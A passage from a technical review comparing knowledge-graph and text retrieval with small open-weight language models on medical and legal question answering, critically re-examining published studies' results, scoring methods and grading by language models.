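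The study compared the prototype with ChatGPT, Claude and BioMistral, but not with the same local model without the graph, so it can't show what the graph added. The two medical reviewers rated the prototype's answers about as relevant as BioMistral's.

One of its replies looked harmless but left out a detail the user needed. A general practitioner asked how to diagnose gestational diabetes. The system described a blood test after a sugary drink and added that a health care provider must confirm the diagnosis. It gave no glucose threshold, so the doctor still couldn't interpret a result.

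### Graph, text and both after surgery

Prabha and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic made the most careful comparison of graph and text retrieval. All three systems used the same recovery advice and the same model. One searched only the graph, one searched only the text, and a combined system searched both. Three clinicians graded every answer without knowing which system had produced it, and the majority grade counted. The table shows the number of acceptable answers.

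| Questions | Graph only | Text only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recovery (200) | 99 | 197 | 199 |
| Emergencies (20) | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Off-topic (30) | 28 | 25 | 28 |
| Total (250) | 140 (56.0%) | 237 (94.8%) | 242 (96.8%) |

The combined system correctly handled five questions that text search got wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two systems were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would have a 6% probability under the exact McNemar test, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Three of the five questions were off-topic, such as one about the weather, and the right response was to decline. The graph therefore improved at most two of the 220 clinical answers.

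Even those two may not be due to the graph, because the combined system also ran a second text search. For 112 of the 250 questions, its final answer was a copy of the text-only answer. The combined system took an average of 10.7 seconds per question, compared with 4.6 for text alone.

The graph-only system did badly even though its prompts included source passages linked to the retrieved facts. Showing the passage beside a triple can restore a condition the triple left out, but it can't help when the search started from the wrong entry. Results by topic ranged from nine out of ten on pain management to none out of ten on diet.

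The graph-only system also declined to answer fewer than 1% of the questions, so nearly all its failures were replies that a patient might have followed. The paper reports 98% precision for the system, but only answers to off-topic questions lower that figure. The paper counts a wrong answer about a wound as a missed answer rather than a false one.

The graph was crude, with five kinds of relation and no link to a standard medical vocabulary. Prabha and colleagues expect that connecting it to UMLS would help, which seems likely for matching "itchy" with "pruritus". The comparison didn't include a model without retrieval, so some of the correct answers may not have needed it.

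### Missed emergencies

The 20 emergency questions are the most direct test of harmful advice in these studies. A correct reply had to send the patient for urgent help instead of offering routine advice. The text-only and combined systems each failed five questions. Both failed the questions about a hot, swollen and painful leg, which suggests a blood clot, and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm.

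Both systems had explicit instructions to escalate emergencies, so better retrieval alone would not necessarily have prevented these errors. Prabha and colleagues recommend that fixed rules check for such symptoms before any search begins, and that a clinician review every reply. Fixed rules suit a small local model because ordinary software can apply them.

The other studies tested safety less directly. Li and colleagues included 16 questions on contraindications, side effects and similar matters, but did not publish separate results for them. The study with ten doctors reports no misleading suggestions in 20 uses of the system. With so few uses, the true rate of misleading suggestions could still be as high as about 14%, even if all 20 were independent.

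### Faithful answers and correct answers

The influenza study shows that answers can be faithful to the retrieved facts and still be inaccurate or incomplete. The experts found at least one unsupported factual statement in 11 of 78 answers from the unaided model and in none of the answers based on the graph. But the graph answers scored only 3.05 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.02 for the unaided model, and 3.11 for completeness, compared with 2.42. The model had instructions to use only the retrieved facts and to say when these were insufficient. This probably kept out invented facts without ensuring that the answers contained the right ones.

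The test favoured the graph, because Li and colleagues wrote the questions and reference answers mainly from the same publications. Twenty of the 80 questions asked about the sources of the evidence, and an unaided model is unlikely to answer those correctly. The graph raised the average score by 1.02 points per question, or about 82 points in total. Those 20 questions could contribute up to 100 points, so they could account for the whole gain. Without results by category, the gain on treatment questions is unknown.

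Even the experts' accuracy scores depend on the literature behind the graph. If trials of a medicine exaggerate its benefits, the model's reply can match both the graph and the reference answer and still be wrong.

Automated grading confuses the two qualities in other ways. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* reports an average of 0.71 for faithfulness and 0.98 for correctness on its ten questions. One answer received full marks for correctness although it wrongly included a subtype of the disease. Another lost half its marks for faithfulness because it described a test as "facial nerve percussion" without saying exactly where to tap. A developer who relied on these scores would worry about the second answer, which is harmless, and miss the error in the first.

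In the Mayo Clinic study, both Gemini and clinicians graded the answers. Gemini, which had also written them, flagged 33 text-only answers and 27 combined ones for hallucination. The clinicians marked 13 text-only answers and 8 combined ones wrong. Both sets of counts could be right, because an acceptable answer can still contain an invented detail. But Gemini compared the answers with a reference written in advance, not with the facts the system had retrieved, and the separate faithfulness score failed to run. The study therefore measured clinical correctness well but provided little evidence of whether the answers were faithful to the retrieved facts.

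### Ten doctors with and without the system

The hormone-disorder study is the only one of the five that measured doctors' diagnoses. Each doctor worked through simulated cases alone and then repeated them with the graph system. The average time to reach a conclusion fell by 135.5 seconds.

Familiarity could explain this saving, because the doctors had already taken the patient's history in the first round. The researchers write in their methods section that the times do not allow causal conclusions, but in the abstract they credit AI assistance with a significant reduction. The average saving was 232 seconds on the unusual case but only 39 seconds on the typical case, where four of the nine doctors with complete times were slower. The averages leave out a tenth doctor, who reached no diagnosis with the system and became less confident.

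Diagnoses improved more clearly. Without the system, the doctors named the disorder in one of 20 attempts and never identified the exact subtype. With it, they identified the subtype in six attempts and only the disorder in another 11, according to the paper's tables. (Its discussion gives lower counts, five and eight.) However, the graph covered only this disorder and epilepsy, so the system could suggest little else. In a real clinic, nobody would know in advance that the patient had one of these two diseases.

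Most of the doctors felt more confident about the typical case after using the system, but only one of them identified the correct subtype.

### Why accuracy falls over several turns

In a real consultation, what the system needs to look up changes as the patient talks. Suppose a patient first mentions bruises, then a blood thinner, and finally a prescription for fluconazole. If the system searches with only the latest message, it misses the blood thinner. If it searches with the whole conversation, it also retrieves facts about injuries and blood disorders because of the bruises, which leaves less room in the prompt for the drug interaction.

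An early mistake can also persist. The software might link "blood thinner" to clopidogrel and keep retrieving facts about clopidogrel even after the patient says the drug is warfarin. The model's input also includes its own earlier replies, so it may stick to a conclusion it drew from the wrong facts.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, measured the loss with 750 general-knowledge questions that each required several facts. They split each question into clues, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. They tested ten models, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the models' average scores, out of 100, for word overlap with the correct answer.

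| Retrieval | Full question at once | Clues over several turns, search uses all user messages | Clues over several turns, search uses latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 19.0 | – |
| Text (average of three methods) | 42.8 | 36.6 | 35.3 |
| Graph (average of four methods) | 44.2 | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Every average was lower in conversation, including the one without retrieval. Graph retrieval also helped less over several turns, mostly when the search left out the user's earlier messages. Its advantage over no retrieval fell from 21.2 points to 20.9 when the search used all the user's messages, and to 18.4 when it used only the latest one. On average, graph methods lost slightly less than text methods.

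Answers scored 11.6 points lower in conversation even when the search, which used all the user's messages, retrieved every supporting passage in both settings. The models evidently had trouble combining facts that arrived at different times. Their answers also varied more from run to run in conversation.

The losses in a medical setting would probably be larger than these. The score counted the best answer anywhere in the conversation, and the simulation stopped once the model got the question right, but a patient might already have acted on an earlier wrong answer.

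Repeating all the clues in every message, or in one final message, helped. For graph methods that first extract names or keywords from the question, this could fully restore the score they got when asked a single question. A clinic could do something similar by having the system summarise the patient's account, ask the patient to correct the summary, and search again with the corrected version. The correction step matters because a small model could introduce errors into the summary.

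Evidence from real medical conversations is less clear about whether early errors persist. On the Reddit threads that Munnangi and Savage used, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the first question to 59 on the third. After a wrong answer, its next answer was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 6% after a fully correct one. One error may have caused the next, but difficult cases would also produce this pattern.

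To separate the two explanations, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier replies with the physicians'. If early errors were the main cause, scores should have recovered. Instead, GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, to 50, and only Claude Haiku improved significantly, by less than 4 points. They conclude that follow-up questions are harder in themselves. But the physicians' replies were much shorter, which may have left GPT-5 with less information to work from. Neither this study nor Handa and Azad's measured how long a wrong link to a graph entry persists, so that part of the explanation is plausible but untested.

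*GraphMed-LT* (2025) deals with the scattered evidence by building a separate graph for each patient. After every turn, the system adds new facts about the patient and related medical knowledge, and a specially trained model uses the updated graph. On three sets of multi-turn medical conversations, it beat strong alternatives by up to 6.3 percentage points. A clinic using such a graph would also need a way to delete facts. For example, if a patient first says they take no other medicines and later remembers they take warfarin, the system must delete the earlier statement.

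## Other tests on legal questions

Researchers have tested knowledge graphs far less on law than on medicine. Few studies pair a legal graph with a small open-weight model, and the main ones used exam keys, court records or software, not lawyers, to score the answers. Yuan and colleagues raised accuracy on the Chinese judicial exam from 65.06% to 72.80%, but their graph may have contained the exam answers. Legal graphs are scarce, partly because a legal rule often loses something essential when reduced to a triple.

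### What a triple leaves out of a legal rule

*An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) identifies three features that make legal texts hard to search: hierarchy, cross-references and successive versions. Hierarchy matters because a regulation normally can't override the statute it implements, and a definition may apply only to the chapter that contains it. A triple taken from a single article doesn't show whether the article belongs to a statute or a regulation, or how widely a definition applies. It also doesn't show the country, though the same question can have opposite answers in two jurisdictions.

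Changes in the law cause errors that are easy to miss. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) describes a graph that links legal answers to the versions of the articles they cite. The graph revealed 28,540 outdated answers. In 2,525 citations, the article number now belongs to a different rule, so a reader who looks it up finds a real article containing the wrong rule.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes one remedy, software that extracts an "as of" date from the question and searches only the versions of the law in force on that day. This works if the question states the relevant date, but a client may not know it.

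Applying some legal terms also requires judgment. A graph can store the rule that a landlord must give "reasonable" notice, but it can't determine whether nine days' notice was reasonable.

### One rule with its exception and date

Su, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *STARD*, quote Article 1226 of the Chinese Civil Code, which makes a hospital liable if it publishes a patient's medical records without consent. A careless extraction might produce this triple:

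(publishing medical records, creates liability for, hospital)

Suppose a patient agreed in writing that a hospital could print her records in a training manual, and now asks whether the hospital owes her compensation. A model given only this triple will probably answer yes, but the correct answer under the article is no.

As with the metformin rule, the solution is a separate entry with the exception and the dates. The graph also keeps the pre-2021 rule, which had another condition.

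| | Current rule | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Civil Code, Article 1226 | Tort Liability Law, Article 62 |
| Conduct | Publishing medical records | Publishing medical records |
| Exception | The patient consented | The patient consented |
| Further condition | None | The patient suffered harm |
| Result | The hospital is liable | The hospital is liable |
| In force | From 1 January 2021 | 1 July 2010 to 31 December 2020 |

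Each cell becomes a triple, such as (current rule, exception, patient consented). Software can then choose the rule by date. If a hospital published a patient's records in 2019 without consent but did the patient no harm, the earlier rule normally applies and the hospital isn't liable. If it did the same in 2022, the current rule applies and the hospital is liable.

The system can also use the exception to identify what to ask the patient. If her message doesn't mention consent, the system should ask about it before answering, because the omission doesn't mean she refused. Whether a general form she signed on admission counts as consent can't be determined from the structure. The graph can link the article to court decisions on this question, but a lawyer still has to judge which decision applies.

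### Graphs built from statutes

Statutes have an advantage over medical guidelines because their numbering already provides much of the graph. *Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (2026) describes a graph of 58 German federal codes, broken down to individual sentences and sub-items. It has 168,000 entries and 22,000 cross-references, and it covers 90.3% of the provisions cited in a test set of decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. That figure counts only provisions, and a judge may still need earlier decisions to apply them.

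Cross-references can help a system find the second article a question needs. Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026), in *TUSI*, built a graph of 7,261 articles from 50 Iranian statutes and tested retrieval on real questions put to lawyers. Each question needed one to three articles. Following the graph's links raised the share of relevant articles among the top five results by up to 8 percentage points. This figure measures retrieval, and a model could still misread the articles retrieved.

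About two thirds of the entries in the Iranian graph have no outgoing reference, so explicit references alone would leave many articles isolated. Karimi and colleagues therefore added links from expert commentaries, which exist for 28% of the articles. Without such a link, an exception in another statute may be impossible to find, because neither text has to mention the other.

Court decisions are harder to convert into knowledge graphs. In *Automated Creation of the Legal Knowledge Graph*, d'Amato, Rubini and colleagues (2025) extracted 10,325 triples from 73 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on violence against women. Most of the questions they designed the graph to answer are about details such as the ruling's date, the state involved, the articles considered and whether the judges were unanimous. These details would help a lawyer find a relevant case, but they include little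 of the court's reasoning. The team also used language models to build a version of the graph, which was easier to scale up but less accurate.

### Small open models with a legal graph

In *LegalGraphRAG*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain for a small model. Their system reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case and predicts the charge. One part of its graph links past cases to the relevant articles of law and offences, and another groups cases by features such as the defendant's conduct and state of mind. A third part links each article to official interpretations and a checklist of its conditions. The model collects similar cases, tests the facts against the checklists, discards articles that don't apply, and names the charge.

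| Method | Model | Average accuracy on charges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Qwen3-8B | 35.2% |
| Text retrieval | Qwen3-8B | 33.3% |
| LightRAG | Qwen3-8B | 30.5% |
| HippoRAG 2 | Qwen3-8B | 43.1% |
| LegalGraphRAG | Qwen3-8B | 49.5% |
| Unaided | DeepSeek-V3.1, far larger | 42.8% |

The system scored 14.3 points higher than the unaided model but still got about half the charges wrong. The paper reports a gain of 19.9 points, but its own averages give 14.3, as does a simple mean of its eight categories.

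Much of the gain seems to come from how the graph separates cases from rules. On one of the two test sets, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 33.7% when the team removed the layered graph, and to 37.5% when they removed only the step that checks each article's conditions. That step matters because documents that look relevant but aren't lower accuracy. In a separate trial with ordinary text retrieval, adding six such documents to the correct ones cut accuracy on charges from 42.8% to 29.8%.

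A graph of past cases can leak answers because it links each case to the offence. One of the two test sets consists of cases with several defendants, so a co-defendant's judgment in the graph could reveal the charge. Anyone who repeats the test should first remove from the graph every case that shares its facts with a test question.

Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, tested a model with only 3 billion parameters, Granite 4 Micro, along with four larger ones. Their 42 questions concerned the EU's AI Act and two sets of voluntary guidance on AI risks. Each model built two graphs from these documents, one with fixed types of entry and one with types it chose itself. For simple questions, the software looked up similar entries and their neighbours. For harder ones, the model was supposed to explore the graph and select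 the facts. (The paper also mentions putting the whole graph in the prompt, but its results compare only the two graphs with no retrieved material.)

The table shows Granite's scores from 0 to 1, based mostly on overlap with the expected answer.

| Task | Questions | No context | Graph with fixed types | Graph with free types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a term | 8 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| List related items | 8 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
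| Find a detail | 7 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Join several facts | 6 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Judge whether program code complies | 8 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Compare documents | 5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The graph helped Granite with lookups but not with multi-hop questions, which are supposed to be a graph's strength. When Granite had to explore the graph itself, it found an average of 0.5 relevant entries per question, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5-mini. Think-on-Graph did badly with small models for a similar reason. Baldwin and Ghanavati suggest that small models skip this exploration and use only the direct lookup.

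These samples are tiny, and the improvement in judging code amounts to about two questions out of eight. All five models improved overall under a second grading method, in which GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers. But the prompts also included the original passages behind the retrieved facts, and the study has no comparison with text retrieval, so the passages alone might have produced the same gains.

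### Graph, text and both on six regulations

*Benchmarking KG-based RAG Systems* (Ongris, Darari and colleagues, 2025) compares retrieval from knowledge graphs with retrieval from text. Its 251 questions cover three EU directives and three Indonesian government regulations, and GPT-4o drafted many of them. GPT-4o also wrote nearly all the answers and graded them. An answer counted as "good" if it scored above 0.5 out of 1.

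| Retrieval | Average score | Good answers out of 251 | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only (LlamaIndex) | 0.57 | 125 | 3.3 |
| Nearby graph entries (Nano GraphRAG) | 0.65 | 148 | 7.4 |
| Nearby graph entries (LightRAG) | 0.65 | 147 | 6.4 |
| Nearby and broader graph search (LightRAG) | 0.76 | 186 | 7.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0.78 | 190 | 4.2 |
| Text only | 0.82 | 221 | 1.8 |
| Graph and text (LlamaIndex) | 0.85 | 216 | 3.1 |
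| Graph and text (LightRAG) | 0.86 | 219 | 9.3 |

In tests by Ongris and colleagues, the graph-only system did much worse than text retrieval. The comparison between text and combined retrieval is less clear. Ongris and colleagues conclude that combined retrieval works best, and their average scores support this, but those averages give a regulation with 18 questions the same weight as one with 87. When each question counts equally, text retrieval alone produced slightly more good answers than either combined system. It was also the fastest.

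An Indonesian tax regulation shows why. The graph contained the income thresholds and the tax rates, joined by relations such as "up to", "above" and "subject to tax rate". Each triple may have been accurate, but the graph didn't record which rate applied to which income band. The graph-only system scored 0.51 on this regulation, and adding the original text raised the score to 0.90.

The embedding model used for search also affected the scores. On the same regulation, HippoRAG 2 scored 0.69 with a model trained mainly on English and 0.94 with a multilingual one. That difference is larger than the gap between text retrieval and most of the graph systems, so a court working in a language other than English should check its embedding model before attributing poor results to the graph.

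The test was easier than real legal research because each search covered only the regulation the question was based on, and one regulation had just five articles. The test also didn't include any small open models.

### Why scores on the Chinese judicial exam differ so much

Su and colleagues tested three models separately on JEC-QA's questions about legal concepts and its questions about cases. They gave each model ten articles found either by keyword search or by a search model trained on questions from the public.

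| Model | Concepts: unaided / keyword / trained search | Cases: unaided / keyword / trained search |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3, 6B | 19.4% / 22.4% / 23.7% | 18.5% / 18.9% / 20.0% |
| Baichuan 2, 13B | 26.6% / 28.8% / 29.1% | 23.1% / 23.3% / 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.6% / 29.3% / 25.2% | 18.7% / 23.3% / 19.3% |

Text retrieval helped more on concept questions than on case questions, where the two open models gained at most 1.5 points. A model often needs one article to answer a concept question, but on a case question it must also apply the article.

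Yuan and colleagues measured 65% for a 7-billion-parameter model with no retrieval at all, more than twice the best score in this table. The scoring rule could explain much of the gap. Su and colleagues describe every question as allowing several correct options, although about half have only one. If a model has to pick exactly the right set, it must judge all four options correctly. Suppose it judges each option correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the mark is then

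p⁴

Under the strict rule, a model that gets 70% of the individual options right would score 24%, and one that gets 90% right would score 66%. Telling the model that a question has only one correct option makes the question easier, because the model can no longer lose the mark by choosing a second option.

The selection of questions in Yuan and colleagues' sample could have a similar effect. For example, a model that gets 65% of single-answer questions and 25% of the others right would score 45% on an even mixture, but 65% on a sample of only single-answer questions.

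The models also differ in age. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, on another Chinese legal benchmark, the specialised model DISC-LawLLM-7B scored 0.448 and the newer general model Qwen3-8B scored 0.641. Newer models may also have seen more exam questions in training. Su and colleagues suspect this of Baichuan 2 on a different test, charge prediction, where it scored 85% without retrieval and 77% to 82% with retrieved articles.

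The two JEC-QA studies tested no model in common, so their results can't show how much each cause contributes. To be useful, a JEC-QA score would need to come with the scoring rule and separate results for single-answer and multiple-answer questions.

Exam questions also use the law's own vocabulary, which clients rarely do. Someone bitten by a neighbour's pet, for example, needs the articles on damage caused by "domestic animals". For the STARD collection, law students found the relevant articles for 1,543 questions from the public. Keyword search returned 33% of the relevant articles in its top five results, and the trained search model returned 52%. The trained model reached 91% with 100 results, but at an average of about 120 words per article, a small model would have to process about 12,000 words.

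### Three models take a Polish exam

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One was Bielik, a Polish open model with 11 billion parameters, slightly above the usual range for a small model. Both systems tested retrieved text without using a knowledge graph. The basic system searched statutes and regulations, while the advanced one also searched rulings and commentaries and rewrote the question before searching.

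| Model and exam | Unaided | Basic, search with question | Basic, search with question and options | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, earlier exams | 77.9% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 88.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, earlier exams | 69.5% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 85.1% |
| Bielik, earlier exams | 65.9% | 68.3% | 67.1% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 exam | 72% | 78% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 exam | 64% | 62% | 54% | 67% of the 30 answered |
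| Bielik, 2025 exam | 64% | 72% | 78% | 70% |

Basic retrieval lowered Claude's score in all four comparisons, by up to 10 points, while GPT-4.1 and Bielik improved. Claude's largest loss was only five answers, because the 2025 exam had 50 questions. The advanced system raised Bielik's score by 11.5 points on the earlier exams, which the team had used to develop the system, but by only 6 on the 2025 exam. A law office that tunes its system on old questions should likewise expect a smaller gain on new ones.

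*GAIus* (Matak and Chudziak, 2025) reports that retrieval from the Polish Civil Code produced much larger gains on entrance questions for legal training. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 31% to 86%. GPT-3.5's score rose by 419%, so it must have started below 20%. Guessing among three options would get 33%, so the scoring probably required more than the right option, such as a reference to the right article, which retrieval would help the model provide.

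The written part of the Polish exam required a judgment in a procurement dispute, and the pass mark was 50 out of 100 points. The official examiners and GPT-4o both graded the answers.

| Model | Examiners, total | GPT-4o, total | Examiners, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
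| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o gave high marks to three judgments that the examiners failed, and it barely distinguished the best judgments from the worst. The examiners found irrelevant and non-existent provisions in the judgments. They said that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem, and warned that GPT-4.1's text looked authentic at first glance. These results cast doubt on any legal study that relies on a language model for grading, including the comparison by Ongris and colleagues.

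Models can still reason poorly when they have the right law. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave the models' written answers an average of 25.6 out of 100. Supplying statutes chosen by experts raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, includes newer open-weight models. Even with the correct sections in the prompt, none of them reliably applied the statute to the facts of the case.

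Small models did much better when Karp and colleagues gave them a narrower job. In 101 procurement cases, the models only had to extract facts such as the date of an appeal, the fee paid and the fee required. For supplies, for example, the required fee is 7,500 zloty if the contract notice appeared in the national bulletin and 15,000 if it appeared in the EU's journal. Bielik gave the correct fee in 94% of cases. It averaged 92.5% on yes-or-no items and 96.4% on the others, compared with about 98% for GPT-4.1 on both. Ordinary software then calculated the deadline and wrote the formal assessment from fixed sentences. GPT-4o had to tidy the format of Bielik's output, so a fully local version would need a replacement for that step.

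A model can also do well on multiple-choice legal questions without a graph. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes an open model with 27 billion parameters that passed the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The model has had light further training, searches statutes and case summaries as text, and chooses its answer by a vote among four attempts. It needs a 48-gigabyte graphics card, which most office computers lack, but it doesn't need a data centre.

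### Error rates of commercial research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial research services that use retrieval: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. According to Karp and colleagues, the services hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The tests date from 2024 and the companies have since revised their products, so current rates may differ.

These figures can't be compared directly with exam scores, because research questions have no answer choices. Karimi and colleagues also note that the errors include "misgrounded" answers, whose sources don't support them. A local system could score 75% on an exam and still cite the wrong article for many of its correct answers. For a fair comparison, a law office would have to put the same questions to both systems and have a lawyer check that each cited source supports the answer.

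## Comparing the graph with text retrieval, a better model and further training

Instead of spending weeks building a graph, an institution could try a newer or larger model, text retrieval or further training. The choice depends on how many errors each option removes on the same questions. A newer model is the obvious one to test first, because downloading it and rerunning the test takes about a day, whereas an expert would need about eight weeks to check the new triples from a single revised diabetes guideline.

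### A newer model of the same size

Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-7B with a graph, and its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, without one. Both models came out in 2024 and need about the same memory. The table compares their results on CMB-Exam, with Pilot as the graph method, and includes the much larger Qwen2-72B.

| Category | Qwen1.5-7B with graph | Qwen2.5-7B unaided | Qwen2-72B unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
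| Physicians | 75.35% | 71.74% | 84.57% |
| Technicians | 72.95% | 66.93% | 83.97% |
| Nurses | 85.37% | 80.96% | 89.78% |
| Pharmacists | 77.35% | 77.56% | 90.18% |
| Graduate entrance | 80.16% | 80.36% | 87.78% |
| Undergraduate courses | 76.91% | 74.15% | 83.97% |

Qwen2.5-7B without the graph scored about the same as Qwen1.5-7B with it on the pharmacists' and graduate-entrance questions, and 3 to 6 points lower on the rest. On average, adding the graph raised Qwen1.5-7B's score by 13.8 points, and switching to Qwen2.5-7B raised it by 11.0. The newer model, which is free to download, therefore gave about four fifths as much improvement as the graph, even though the graph may have contained exam answers.

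The medical model OpenBioLLM-70B scored 54% on the pharmacists' questions, 24 points below Qwen2.5-7B, a general model a tenth its size. OpenBioLLM's medical training may have been mostly in English.

An institution can also add a graph to the newer model. On ExplainCPE, the purpose-built graph raised Qwen2.5-7B from 69.8% to between 77.9% and 79.1%, depending on which of six methods was used. With the older model, the same methods' scores were spread over 11 points, so the choice of method mattered much less with the newer one. A fairer test would have used the outside graph that lowered the older model's scores, but Yuan and colleagues did not try it with Qwen2.5-7B.

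Small models have improved a lot since then. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models without retrieval in September 2026. They used MedQA, MedMCQA and 303 questions from MedBullets, a set of patient cases for American exam preparation. The memory figures below assume 4-bit compression and cover only the weights.

| Model | Memory | MedQA | MedMCQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
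| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4 GB | 67.5% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Ministral, 8B | 4 GB | 77.4% | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| MedGemma, 4B (medical) | 2 GB | 85.6% | 73.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 4.5 GB | 91.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS, 21B | 10.5 GB | 85.3% | 68.8% | 72.3% |
| MedGemma, 27B (medical) | 13.5 GB | 92.0% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | 17.5 GB | 91.9% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Hosted | 94.7% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
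| Human experts | – | 87.0% | 90.0% | – |

Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 3.5 9B would cut errors on MedQA by 75%, from 414 to 103 out of 1,273 questions. The same change would remove 38% of the errors on MedMCQA and 47% on MedBullets. Graphs removed at most a tenth of small models' errors on MedQA and MedMCQA, and most of those tests used Llama 3 or models of similar age. Newer models make fewer errors, which leaves fewer for a graph to correct.

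Some of Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy comes from longer reasoning. It used about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt, compared with 1,700 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a graphics card that generates 50 tokens a second, that is nearly two minutes per question instead of about half a minute. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the models through online services, so a compressed copy on a clinic's computer could score lower.

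Exam scores also overstate how well these models would answer a question from a doctor or patient, who wouldn't supply answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The smaller model from each developer averaged about 44%, and the gap between small and large models widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Part of the drop may come from questions such as "which of these is false?", which have no single answer without options.

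Memorised questions probably explain less of the scores. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest 9%. Qwen 3.5 9B answered 71% of all questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them. It may still have seen some of these in training, because a model can recognise a question that it can't write out.

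There is less evidence in law comparing generations of small models, but it points the same way. For example, the general model Qwen3-8B outscored the older legal specialist DISC-LawLLM-7B.

### Text retrieval

If a good current model still lacks facts, text retrieval is usually the next option to test. It did better than a graph alone on the Mayo Clinic's questions about recovery from surgery and on six EU and Indonesian regulations, and it matched a graph on invented drug facts.

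Comparisons outside medicine and law give mixed results. *UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (2026) argues that text retrieval is "almost enough". It compared several graph systems with text retrieval, and Microsoft's GraphRAG always came last. *HVM-GraphRAG* (2026) found that on complex documents, graph methods did not consistently beat BM25, a keyword search method from the 1990s, and often took longer.

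A graph did help in *Graph-Augmented Retrieval for Cross-Entity Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026). It improved the answers to 52 of 100 questions, made 23 worse and left 25 about the same. It helped most when a question depended on how companies affect one another, for example through a supply chain. Answering a question took 9.0 seconds instead of 7.4, and the retrieved material was 79% longer.

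A Newcastle University study, *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wedge, Stutter and colleagues, 2026), also found that the graph helped with questions that combine several documents. It tested GPT-5.4 on 510 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia articles. One question was how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad. With text retrieval alone, the model found the right period but missed some of the novels, and it answered correctly when it also had the graph.

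Their graph records which sections and paragraphs belong to each article and which articles link to one another. It contains no extracted facts such as (Hemingway, wrote, a novel). Ordinary software can build such a graph from an article's headings and links, or from a statute's numbering and cross-references. The researchers also wrote the database queries themselves, so the model only had to choose among them.

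The table gives the median number of answers over three runs, so the rows may not add up to 510. An answer counts as correct only if it is complete and has no errors.

| Retrieval | Correct | Wrong or incomplete | Declined | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 301 | 35 | 1,108 |
| Text | 58 | 84 | 363 | 41,694 |
| Text and graph | 142 | 191 | 177 | 45,695 |

Adding the graph to text retrieval led the model to answer more questions but did not make its answers much more reliable. The numbers of correct and wrong answers both more than doubled, and accuracy on answered questions rose only from 41% to 43%. The reduction in hallucinations in the paper's title is relative to the model without retrieval.

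Whether that is an improvement depends on L, the cost of a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 point. The two systems score

text: 58 − 84L

text and graph: 142 − 191L

The graph is worth adding only if L is below about 0.8. With the researchers' more lenient scoring, which gives credit for partly correct answers, the limit rises to about 1.5. A hospital that considers a wrong answer 19 times as bad as a correct one is good would do better to decline every question than to use either system. (The model did best without retrieval because it had evidently learned much of Wikipedia in training, which wouldn't be true of a hospital's own files.)

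A small local model might struggle with this system because it has to choose search tools repeatedly and read about 40,000 tokens per question. Even GPT-5.4 read whole articles unnecessarily until Wedge and colleagues told it how to search more efficiently.

The Vector Institute's *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs* (Kore and Krishnan, 2026) reports a larger gain. Kore and Krishnan wrote 100 questions about technology companies' quarterly reports, many of which required comparing figures from two reports. Their system searches the graph for relevant entries and then retrieves the passages those entries came from. Compared with text retrieval, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 55% and GPT-4o-mini's from 36% to 56%.

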